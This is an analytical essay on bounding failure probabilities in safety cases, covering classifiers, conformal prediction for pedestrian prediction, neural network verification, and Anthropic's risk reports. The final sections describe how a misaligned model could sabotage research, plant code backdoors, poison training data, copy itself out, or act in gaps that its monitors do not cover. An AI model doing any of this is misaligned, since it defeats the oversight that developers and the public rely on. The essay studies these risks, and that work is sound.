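A shared cause can also be an ordinary configuration mistake. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate models that check conversations, to block help with biological weapons. In August 2026 it disclosed that these classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access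 and generated around 133 million exchanges.

According to The Next Web, a single flag, meant only for internal use, switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers received no record of exchanges that the classifiers would have caught. Vetting the contractors could have been another layer of protection, but Anthropic left this to outside vendors, many of which screened too weakly to stop an attacker.

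An analyst could have drawn this as an AND gate over "the classifier fails to block a dangerous exchange" and "the later review misses it". The flag belongs under both inputs. Since it is enough to defeat both safeguards, it forms a cut set by itself, and the union bound gives

P(both safeguards fail) ≤ P(flag is on) + P(both safeguards fail and flag is off).

Suppose, for illustration, that each safeguard independently misses 1% of dangerous exchanges when it is running, and that the flag is wrongly on for 1 dangerous exchange in 200. Both safeguards then fail in up to 51 of every 10,000 dangerous exchanges. The flag accounts for 50 of these, so making the classifier more accurate would hardly change the total.

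Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from the incident. If he heard that someone had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that the person had bypassed them rather than found a prompt that fooled them. Attacks on a working classifier measure only its miss rate. To bound the probability that traffic bypasses the classifier, a developer has to check which traffic reaches it.

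Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, which did not depend on the flag. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which people tried to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about what the contractors did, but the classifiers did not contribute to that outcome. Anthropic concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely.

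### Why asking again may not help

Repeating the Miller–Rabin test makes an error less likely because the chance of error in each round has a fixed upper limit, whatever the input. A language model can also give a fresh random answer each time, but its chance of error may be far higher on some inputs than on others.

Let p be the probability that the assistant misreads a particular record. If the team asks twice, and the two answers are independent for any given record, then over all records

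P(both answers wrong) = average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p.

The variance measures how much p differs between records. It is zero if every record is equally difficult, and the team can square the average error rate only in that case. The next table compares three ways for an assistant to have an average error rate of 1%.

| Where the errors come from | Both of two answers wrong | All of ten answers wrong |
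|---|---|---|
| Every record has a 1% chance of being misread | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10^20 |
| 2% of records have a 50% chance, the rest none | 1 in 200 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 1% of records are always misread, the rest never | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, repetition does not help. For example, the assistant might always misread an obsolete unit because it never learned what the unit meant. Asking it ten times would then produce ten mistakes with the same cause. If the team has switched off the model's randomness, the repeated answers will be copies of the first.

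The Miller–Rabin test has another advantage, which is that a round that detects a composite number proves it is composite, so one such round outweighs any number of rounds that detect nothing. When the assistant gives different answers for the same record, the team doesn't know which is right. A majority vote reduces errors on records the assistant usually reads correctly, but increases them on records it usually misreads. If the assistant misreads a record 60% of the time, always making the same mistake, the majority of three answers is wrong about 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers about 98% of the time.

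Repetition is more useful for finding doubtful orders. The clinics could ask the assistant twice and send the record to a doctor whenever the answers differ. This catches many of the random mistakes but misses those the assistant makes both times. To bound how often that happens, the team has to test the whole procedure on many different records, since collecting more answers on the same records can't reveal difficult ones missing from the sample.

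Using a second model might give more independence, but Bensalem and colleagues warn that leading language models share much of their training data. In the three-layer design they propose for AI agents, all the layers also process the same plan. They suggest basing one layer on a model of the physical system that shares no parameters with the language model. This removes one shared cause of failure, though that layer and the language model may still depend on the same faulty sensor.

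### Subtracting overlaps

When any one of the failures is enough to cause harm, a shared cause instead makes the union bound higher than the true probability of harm. A team that knows how often the failures coincide can lower the bound.

The Bonferroni inequalities come from stopping the exact formula for the probability of a union early. Stopping after the single probabilities gives the union bound, which is an upper bound. Stopping after the pairs gives a lower bound, stopping after the triples gives an upper bound, and so on. To see why stopping after the pairs gives a lower bound, consider an outcome that belongs to r of the events. The single probabilities count it r times, and the pairs subtract it r(r−1)/2 times, so its net count is 1 if r is 1 or 2, 0 if r is 3, and −2 if r is 4. No outcome has a net count above 1, so the result can't exceed the true probability of the union.

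A safety case needs an upper bound on failure, so it can't subtract all the pairs. The Hunter–Worsley bound shows which ones it may subtract. Draw a point for each failure event and connect the points with lines that form a tree, meaning that they never make a closed loop. Then

P(A1 or ... or Am) ≤ P(A1) + ... + P(Am) − (sum of P(Ai and Aj) over the connected pairs).

If an outcome belongs to r events, the first part counts it r times. Without closed loops, at most r − 1 lines can connect these r events, so the second part removes the outcome at most r − 1 times and leaves it counted at least once. A tree on m events has at most m − 1 lines, and the tree with the largest total overlap gives the tightest bound.

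Bensalem and colleagues give an example in which this distinction matters. A robot in a care home has to visit three residents, check that they are well and have had enough to drink, and bring water if needed. The first of three safety layers checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules. The second checks that the robot is allowed to act in its surroundings, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls its movements, for instance by stopping it when a resident steps into its path. Each layer covers a different danger, so a failure in any one of them makes the robot unsafe.

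The layers work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, illustrative figures loosely based on published results. Their failure probabilities add to 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23, so the union bound guarantees safety with probability at least 0.77. Good layers can't make up for a bad one. If the second layer's probability falls to 0.75, the guarantee falls to 0.62, and raising the other two to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

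Bensalem and colleagues then suppose that each pair of layers fails together with probability 0.02. They add all three overlaps to 0.77 and present the result, 0.83, as a better lower bound on safety. This is a mistake. Subtracting every pair from the sum of the failure probabilities gives a lower bound on failure, which makes 0.83 an upper bound on safety. Their own exact calculation shows the problem. It assumes that all three layers fail together with probability 0.004, and gives

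P(safe) = 1 − (0.23 − 0.06 + 0.004) = 0.826,

which is less than the supposed minimum of 0.83.

A tree on three events has only two lines, so the Hunter–Worsley bound on the probability of failure is 0.23 − 0.04 = 0.19, which guarantees a probability of safety of at least 0.81. With these overlaps, the true probability of safety is 0.83 minus the probability that all three layers fail together. That joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.02, so the probability of safety lies between 0.81 and 0.83. No guarantee above 0.81 is possible without more information about the joint probability.

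The error is small here but grows with the overlaps. Suppose each pair of layers fails together with probability 0.05. The first layer then fails only when both of the others do, and the true probability of safety is 0.87. Adding back all three overlaps gives 0.92, which is higher than the reliability of the second layer alone. The tree gives the correct 0.87.

The paper gives another figure, 0.857, which is the product of 0.95, the probability that the second layer works if the first does (0.94), and the probability that the third works if both do (0.96). This calculation is also exact and doesn't require independence. But 0.857 and 0.826 can't both be right for the same robot, because with the stated reliabilities, the 0.94 implies that the first two layers fail together with probability 0.043, more than twice the 0.02 assumed in the other calculation. The inputs are invented, so the conflict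 doesn't undermine the design, but a real safety case would need to estimate them all from one consistent set of data.

The tree bound can also tighten a sum over many uses. For the clinics' million orders, the tree can be a chain linking each order to the next. After subtracting the overlaps, a harmful order counts only if the previous order was harmless, so the sum is the expected number of runs of harmful orders. If a faulty update makes 10,000 orders in a row harmful, the sum falls from 100 to about 0.01, close to the true yearly probability of about 1%. If the orders fail independently, neighbouring orders almost never fail together and the sum stays close to 100.

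To subtract an overlap, the team needs a justified lower limit on it, because overestimating the overlap makes the final bound too low. Such limits are hard to get from tests when each failure is rare, since the team would have to see the failures coincide. Listing the shared cause as a separate failure event is often easier. If the chance of a faulty update is at most 1% a year, and each order has at most a 1 in a billion chance of being harmful for any other reason, the yearly bound is 1% + 0.1% = 1.1%. The team could support the first figure with records of past updates and checks on new ones. Establishing the second by random testing would take about 3 billion trials with no harmful orders.

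## Where does the sum already give a valid guarantee for learned components?

A driverless car must keep clear of pedestrians throughout its drive, so its risk is a sum over time, as the clinics' yearly risk is a sum over orders. The car uses a network trained on recordings of people walking to predict where pedestrians will be, and the network is sometimes wrong. Engineers can still use the union bound to prove an upper limit on the probability that a wrong prediction brings the car too close to somebody.

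### An error limit for each moment

The event bounds come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a limit on its next one. Suppose engineers record 19 people whom the network never saw in training, and measure how far each one is from the position the network predicted a second earlier. If a twentieth person comes from the same population, the network's error for that person is equally likely to have any rank among the twenty, so the chance that it is the largest is 1 in 20. A circle around the predicted position, with the largest of the 19 recorded errors as its radius, will therefore contain the twentieth person with at least 95% probability.

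Engineers who tolerate a miss with probability α sort the errors from n calibration runs, which are recordings set aside for this purpose, from smallest to largest. They use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the radius. If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), that position is beyond the end of the list and the method gives no finite radius. The argument uses only the ranks of the errors, so it holds for any network, though an inaccurate network gets larger circles. It requires the new run to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 runs is equally likely. Independent runs from the same distribution satisfy this.

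Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, extended the guarantee to a whole path. They divide the tolerated failure probability δ equally among T time steps and calculate a radius for each step with α = δ/T. The union bound then gives

P(at least one prediction misses by more than its radius) ≤ T × δ/T = δ.

With δ = 5% and 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, or 1 in 400, so the engineers need at least 399 calibration runs. They can use the same runs for every step, because each run records a person's position at all 20 steps. The 20 radii then depend on the same data, which is allowed because the union bound doesn't need independence.

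The car's planner, which is ordinary optimization software, searches for a path that stays at least the safety distance plus the radius from every predicted position. The car can therefore come too close to a pedestrian only if some prediction misses by more than its radius, which proves coverage. The car replans at every step, using predictions that reach several steps ahead. Its next position is safe whenever the newest one-step prediction is off by no more than its radius, so the list still needs only T events.

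The theorem assumes that the planner finds a path at every step. In a dense crowd the circles may leave no room for a path, and then the guarantee does not apply. A safety case would need to count this as a separate failure event with its own bound.

### Measured and guaranteed rates

Lindemann and colleagues tested the circles in a simulation with three pedestrians and 20 steps of an eighth of a second each. They had 2,000 calibration runs, so the radius for each step was the fifth-largest error recorded at that step. In 498 of 500 new runs, the pedestrians stayed inside the circles at all 20 steps, a failure rate of 0.4% compared with the 5% that the guarantee allows. Much of this gap is probably due to overlap, since a pedestrian who has strayed from the predicted path at step 10 is usually still astray at step 11, and the sum counts the failures at both steps.

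In a second simulation, a car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and broke the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. Lindemann and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment, although they present the result as confirmation of their 5% guarantee. The drive lasted 60 steps, but they calculated the radii for 30 because they had only 1,500 calibration runs. With a failure probability of 5%/30 allowed at each step, the total over 60 steps is 10%. They also used the smallest radius from any time for each prediction distance, and let the planner relax the distance rule so that it would always find a path. The result is good evidence that the method works in practice, but a safety case could not cite the theorem for this experiment.

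The 5% is also an average over calibration sets. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) states that the probability in such guarantees covers the calibration data and the new run together. A company that calibrates once and then sells thousands of cars uses the same calibration set for every drive, and that set may give radii that are too small. With 399 runs, the true miss rate at a given step is above 0.25% for about 37% of calibration sets. By the same reasoning as for the zero-failure bound, the company needs about 2,400 runs to be 95% confident that all 20 radii are large enough.

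Stronger guarantees need far more data. The 5% limit in the first simulation covers 20 steps, or two and a half seconds. Lowering it to one in a million would limit each step to 1 in 20 million, which would require about 20 million calibration runs.

A valid region can also be too large to use. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) bounds the error of each single-step prediction, then calculates how far the errors can build up. If each step can multiply the existing error by up to L, a one-step bound of q becomes q × (1 + L + L² + ... + L^(k−1)) after k steps. With L = 1.2 and 20 steps, the final region is about 187 times as wide as the first.

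### One score for the whole path

Some recent planners still use the sum over time, but others do not. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), on a robot that balances on a ball, guarantees each step separately and notes that the union bound would extend the guarantee to the whole path but require larger radii. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes the sum as potentially too conservative and uses a different method.

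This alternative gives each calibration run a single score. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use the run's largest error over all steps, predictions and pedestrians. They first divide each error by a constant that depends on the step and how far ahead the prediction is, so that the large errors of distant predictions don't inflate the circles for near ones. If a new run's score is within the threshold, every prediction error in the run is within its circle's radius, so only one event needs a bound. The table gives the minimum number of calibration runs for a 5% limit over 20 steps.

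| Method | Guarantee that holds on average | Guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A radius for each step, combined by the union bound | 399 | 2,394 |
| One score for the whole path | 19 | 59 |

The clinics saved trials the same way, by counting harmful orders of every kind together instead of bounding each row of their budget separately.

The sum is still useful when engineers want to treat the steps differently. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compares several ways of dividing the same total risk over four steps. The average risk for the whole path stayed close to 6% under three divisions, but the safety margins changed. Giving later steps more of the risk made their margins smaller, which helps if the path is narrow near the end. A baseline with uniform margins was slightly tighter but didn't let engineers vary the margins by step.

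The sum also suits a chain of separate decisions. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) considers language-model agents that take a fixed number of steps. Conformal prediction can give a set of possible answers for each step, and a failure means that the right answer is missing from at least one set. The steps share inputs and the model's internal representations, so their errors tend to coincide. The sum therefore overestimates the chance of failure, but it is still a valid upper bound. The list of failures is complete because the number of steps is fixed, but it covers only missing answers. An agent can still do harm by choosing a wrong answer from a set that contains the right one.

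### When the plan changes the outcome

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car doesn't influence the pedestrians, which is roughly true if it drives cautiously. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* that people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with people facing a car that accelerates. New recordings alone don't solve the problem, because they change the radius, the new radius changes the plan, and people then react to the new plan.

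The method starts with a radius large enough for any permitted plan, such as two metres. After each round of driving, it recalculates the radius from the latest recordings and adds a margin for how far people's paths could shift under the next plan. The guarantee holds in every round, but only under an assumed limit on how strongly the car's movements can affect a person's movements.

Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the car. Rahaman and colleagues simulated ten environments that differed increasingly from the recordings, with a target of 90% safe runs. With the 2022 method, a car that planned its path only once often failed to keep the safety distance. A version with an added margin for the change met the target in all ten environments, but its guarantee requires a valid limit on the size of the change, as do the corrections for deployment discussed earlier.

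A planner can also undermine the guarantee by choosing among many candidate plans, because the plan that looks safest may be the one with the most mistaken forecast. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) forecasts motion under each candidate and notes that its guarantee does not cover all of them at once. If the planner compared 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, the union bound could cover them all with a share of 0.005% each, which requires 19,999 calibration runs. The pedestrian planner avoids this problem as long as people ignore the car, because then its predictions are the same for every plan.

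### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

Conformal prediction treats the network as a black box, but if the network is small enough, engineers can analyze its internals and prove that a particular failure never happens. The bound on that failure's probability is then zero.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid others. Its developers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes and worried that certified aircraft hardware could not hold it, so they explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose safe vertical separation.

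*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for checking the ACAS Xu networks against written properties. Each network contains 300 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we fix which ReLUs have positive inputs, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. But 300 ReLUs allow 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. The Reluplex algorithm temporarily allows a ReLU's output to differ from the value its input requires, tries to correct the mismatch, and considers the two cases separately only if several corrections fail. It therefore settled most questions about ACAS Xu after examining a tiny fraction of the combinations.

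Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many networks and others on one. Two properties state that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, and they proved both on all 42 networks to which they applied. They proved another property on 41 of 45 networks, and the check ran out of time on the other four. One property failed on 35 networks, but they later judged these failures acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. For another property, they found an input for which a network's advice conflicted with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

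Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if these had been drawn at random from real flights and none had shown a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 2 in a million. A proof covers every input in the region, including those between test cases. A failure that is proved impossible has probability zero under every distribution, even when an attacker picks the input, so these bounds can be added without a common distribution, and their sum is zero however long the list is.

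However, the proof itself may be wrong. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results. Nine years later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Many verification algorithms reason about exact numbers, but a running network rounds them, so the two can give different results for inputs very close to a property's boundary. A safety case therefore has to include the correctness of the verification tool among its doubtful premises.

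None of the ten properties rules out a collision. Each covers a particular region of input, such as the one where another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, and Katz and colleagues leave open whether following the advice would keep aircraft apart. The properties also don't cover faulty sensors or aircraft that respond too late. Coverage holds for the harm "a network breaks a listed property", but a safety case would need a separate argument to extend it to the harm "two aircraft collide".

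### How large a network can engineers verify?

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers set in training. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million, but a network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool verified it. The difficulty of verification also depends on the property being checked. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the VGGNet16 properties range from allowing a single pixel to change to allowing small changes in all 150,528 input values. Some other networks with more than 60 million parameters have only two or five inputs.

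Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are especially hard to verify. The team that proposed the competition's vision transformers cut them down to two or three layers, leaving only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. These models classify about 60% of test images correctly. The verifier checks whether changing each input value by at most 1/255 of its range can change the classification of a single image.

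Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect no method to be fast for every network. But the tools are improving, and developers are using AI to help write them. A verifier that two researchers built with Claude Code in two months took second place in 2026. For larger networks, some tools also offer a conformal method, which gives a probability instead of a proof.

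Even a verifier powerful enough for the clinics' language model would need a property to check. One such property is "the dose field never exceeds the maximum for the drug," which is a condition on the output that a computer can evaluate. Nobody knows how to translate "the order never harms the patient" into a complete set of such conditions.

### Dividing risk over time and components

In control engineering, a chance constraint caps the probability of a failure, for instance by requiring that a vehicle have at most a 1% chance of hitting anything on its path. Lars Blackmore, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams used the union bound to plan paths under such constraints, dividing the cap among time steps and obstacles. Choosing the shares is called risk allocation, and a planner can optimize them together with the path.

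Suppose a vehicle's sideways position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the path passes a wall on one side for ten steps. Splitting the 1% equally gives each step 0.1%, which requires a margin of 31 cm from the wall. If one step has only 25 cm of room, the planner has to reject the path under this split. It could instead give that step 0.91% and each of the other nine 0.01%. The margin required at the narrow step then falls to 24 cm, the others rise to 37 cm, and the total is still 1%.

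*CENTRY* applies the same idea to a whole AI system, whose three components are data, hardware and model. Each failure event is one component's risk exceeding its budget at one of the T steps, and each is assigned an equal share of δ/(3T), as described earlier. *CENTRY* defines risk as expected harm, which nobody can observe directly, so it estimates the probability of each event from the system's behaviour.

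The guarantee needs two conditions. The true probability of each event must be at most the estimate plus a calibration error ε, and the system that regulates the AI must keep each estimate at or below δ/(3T) − ε. Together they limit each true probability to δ/(3T), so by the union bound, the probability that any of the 3T events occurs is at most δ.

With δ = 1% and T = 100, there are 300 events and each share is about 3 in 100,000. The calibration error can't exceed this share, and if it equals it, every estimate has to be zero. Establishing even one limit of this size at 95% confidence takes about 90,000 trials without a failure. The theorem also requires the calibration to hold whatever the system has done so far, so an average over many histories is not enough. *CENTRY* states that developers have to establish this for each system. Its sum is valid, but the event bounds it adds are assumptions.

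Coverage is also incomplete. *CENTRY* describes its three-way split as an operational decomposition, not a full causal account, and adds a separate error term for interactions between components. The split excludes human oversight and external tools unless a developer adds them.

### What the working cases have in common

The pedestrian planner and the ACAS Xu networks each do one narrow task, and engineers define failure at that task by quantities they can measure or compute, such as a distance in metres or the order of five scores. They can recognize every failure and either count failures or prove that none can happen. Nobody can check *CENTRY*'s estimate of how much risk a dataset contributed, because nobody can measure the actual contribution.

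The planner's list also comes from a proof. For each time step, it lists a large prediction error as an event, and simple geometry shows that a near miss requires at least one of these events. A child running into the road after a ball would appear in the list as a large prediction error, even if no engineer had thought of that case. The 5% limit allows for such children if they are as common on the road as in the recordings and the car detects them.

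## Do frontier AI developers add up failure events?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, list ways their models could contribute to a catastrophe and argue that each is unlikely. Anthropic has come closest to adding up these risks. In its August 2026 risk report, it defines risk as a sum of expected harms but describes the terms in words such as "low" and "very low" instead of numbers.

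### Pathways to sabotage

In its first report, a pilot on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that sabotage by a misaligned model, one that acts on goals its developers would reject, would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. It did not think these general points were enough, so it also examined nine pathways to sabotage one at a time. It concluded that several kinds of sabotage carried similar, low risks and that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

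By February 2026, Anthropic was covering four threats. It rated sabotage and the production of known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", automated research "very low", and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The executive summary concludes that the risk from each threat is low, then discusses whether the benefits of the company's work outweigh the drawbacks, without rating the combined risk from all four.

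Anthropic now argued against eight sabotage pathways. It estimated how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be, then rated how much reassurance each mitigating factor gave.

| Pathway | Misbehaviour required | Reassurance from the model's apparent lack of such goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly in many small ways | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
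| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding backdoors in code for later models to use | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderately frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself to outside computers | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running secretly on the company's own computers | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
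| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

On the first pathway, a model might write faulty code or pursue an unpromising idea. Each act is easy, but a catastrophe would probably require the model to do this a great many times without performing so badly that staff investigate. Anthropic relied mainly on tests suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 would not often act on such goals. People also still took part in every critical stage of the research, so Anthropic thought deliberate poor work was unlikely to more than quadruple the time a given experiment took. It considered monitoring weak here because a model may not need to reason in writing before doing a simple task badly. The argument is detailed but doesn't produce a probability that could be added to others.

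None of the eight pathways is itself a catastrophe. Anthropic was concerned with sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose that probability is 2% without sabotage and 3% after successful sabotage, and that sabotage succeeds with probability 1 in 1,000. Sabotage then adds 1 in 100,000 to the probability of a catastrophe, which is the amount to include in a sum of catastrophic risks. If the sabotage leads to an attack with a biological weapon, the same harm could also be counted under the weapons threat, which would make the sum a looser upper bound.

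In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The label had not changed despite the increase, and without a numerical scale, nobody outside the company can tell how much more the risk could rise before it did.

### The sum in the August report

The August report covers models that existed on July 15. Its section on misalignment focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic defines the risk as the expected total of catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. It divides this total into three parts:

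expected harm = harm through listed pathways + harm through unlisted pathways + harm from engineered misalignment.

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI model caused on purpose. The other two parts cover misalignment that arises unintentionally, so no harm belongs to more than one part. Anthropic then divides the harm through the eight listed pathways by the kind of misalignment behind it:

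- Known misalignment is a form that the company has reason to think its models have.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

The expected harms from each category add up exactly to the total expected harm, however the categories are related, as long as each piece of harm is counted in only one category. The sum in the union bound is the special case where every failure event counts as one unit of harm, so the expected total is the sum of the events' probabilities.

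Mowshowitz calls the decomposition an "accounting identity", which is true by definition, and says he doesn't know how anyone would calculate the sum or use it. One use is to show which part of the risk each piece of evidence is supposed to reduce. But the identity holds for dangerous models as well as safe ones, so the case for safety depends entirely on the values of the terms.

Anthropic breaks down each of the three terms for listed pathways further:

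expected harm = probability that this misalignment exists × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent.

The last factor has to be a share of the harm rather than of the incidents. Suppose that without safeguards, 99 incidents would cost $1 million each and one would cost $901 million. Safeguards that stop only the 99 small ones prevent 99% of incidents but less than 10% of the harm. A monitor's detection rate can be used as this factor only if the monitor is as good at catching the worst incidents as the mild ones.

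Anthropic has already observed known misalignment, so its probability is high and the argument depends on low expected harm and effective safeguards. Anthropic considers severe unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to contain it. For unknown context-dependent misalignment, it claims that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent it.

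### Eight risks that are each "very low"

As Mowshowitz notes, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. To see why this matters for a sum, suppose "very low" means a probability below 1 in 1,000 over some period and "low" means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Suppose also that no two pathways lead to a catastrophe together, so the union bound is exact.

If the eight pathways each have a probability of 0.1 in 1,000, they add up to 0.8 in 1,000, which is "very low", but at 0.9 in 1,000 each they add up to 7.2 in 1,000, which is "low". Anthropic could truthfully call each pathway "very low" in both cases. To guarantee a "very low" total, it would have to show that the pathways' average probability is below 1 in 8,000, and lower still to allow for unlisted pathways and engineered misalignment.

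A sum of harms is also at least as large as its largest term. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment "low", and Mowshowitz points out that this alone makes the overall rating at least "low". Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low" for a different reason. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, it explained that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In August, it had written that its arguments probably still supported "very low". If the labels are used consistently, the overall risk can't be "very low" while one of its terms is "low".

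According to Mowshowitz, in the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed in that section that its bioweapon classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations. When a developer revises a verbal rating like this, no one can check how far off the original was.

### One premise behind many terms

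The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. Much of the other evidence depends on this claim, because finding no severe misbehaviour in tests or monitoring is much weaker evidence that there is none if models can hide it. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The February report also relied on shared premises, describing the company's prior expectations, alignment tests, safeguards and findings about the model's abilities as "load-bearing" for most of the pathways.

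The next table uses invented figures to show the effect. One unit of harm is the harm done by one catastrophe, and each product uses Anthropic's three factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Expected harm if models lack strong covert capabilities | Expected harm if they have them |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.005 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0005 | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
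| Unknown context-dependent | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.001 |
| Total | 0.0007 | 0.0105 |

If the premise is false, all three terms rise and the total is 15 times as high. With a 10% chance that it is false, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.0007 + 0.1 × 0.0105 = 0.00168, more than twice the figure in the first column, which holds only if the premise is true.

The same premise supports Anthropic's argument that it would stop most harm in time. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would probably need several attempts, that some of them would happen where it monitors its models, that a monitor would detect at least one, and that staff would respond. One of its monitors reads a quarter of the coding sessions in which a model might take an impactful action. Suppose it detects half of the harmful attempts it reads. Each attempt then has a 12.5% chance of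 being detected, and the monitor has a 93% chance of detecting at least one of twenty independent attempts. If the model makes all twenty attempts in places the monitor doesn't cover, that chance is zero.

Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. When staff asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, neither model mentioned these gaps. This is reassuring if the models answered as well as they could, but a model with strong covert capabilities might have deliberately left the gaps out of its answer.

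### Can eight pathways stand for all the others?

Anthropic's seventh claim, that its "threat modeling is sufficient", corresponds to the coverage requirement. In February, Anthropic called the eight pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that strong arguments against each would give reasonably high assurance against catastrophic risk in general. It does not claim that the list is complete, but it expected nearly all the relevant risk to pass through one of the pathways or through something similar that the same safeguards would address.

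A representative list is weaker than a complete one because unlisted pathways add to the total even if each is as improbable as the listed ones. Twenty unlisted pathways, each as likely as the average listed one, would make the total three and a half times as high. To bound the residual event, Anthropic would need to limit the combined risk from unlisted pathways, not just show that a typical one is unlikely.

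Mowshowitz finds the list useful but denies that ruling out eight pathways rules out the rest. He objects that Anthropic repeatedly picks the clearest form of a danger, explains why that form is unlikely, and concludes that the whole danger is unlikely. He also finds the pathways oddly villainous compared with recent events at OpenAI that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He describes most of the damage in those events as incidental, including some corruption of OpenAI's own training process.

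The August definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes and careless code, although Anthropic's sabotage threat in February included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. A model that accidentally ruins an important safety experiment could do as much damage as one that does so on purpose, but none of the three parts of the sum would include this harm. The two ratings therefore cover somewhat different risks, which makes the change from "very low" to "low" harder to interpret.

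Anthropic's best defence of the list is that many of its safeguards don't depend on the list. Its monitors check for signs of the eight pathways, as well as for deception of users, sabotage of the assigned task, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation. An unforeseen plan would often involve at least one of these other behaviours. Similarly, the interlock that AECL added to the Therac-25 after its accidents stopped the wrong beam whatever the cause.

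Anthropic noticed the incidents in its cybersecurity tests only during a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and Mowshowitz asks whether the company would notice the next problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. It is good evidence about one kind of failure, but Anthropic designed it after learning what that failure looked like.

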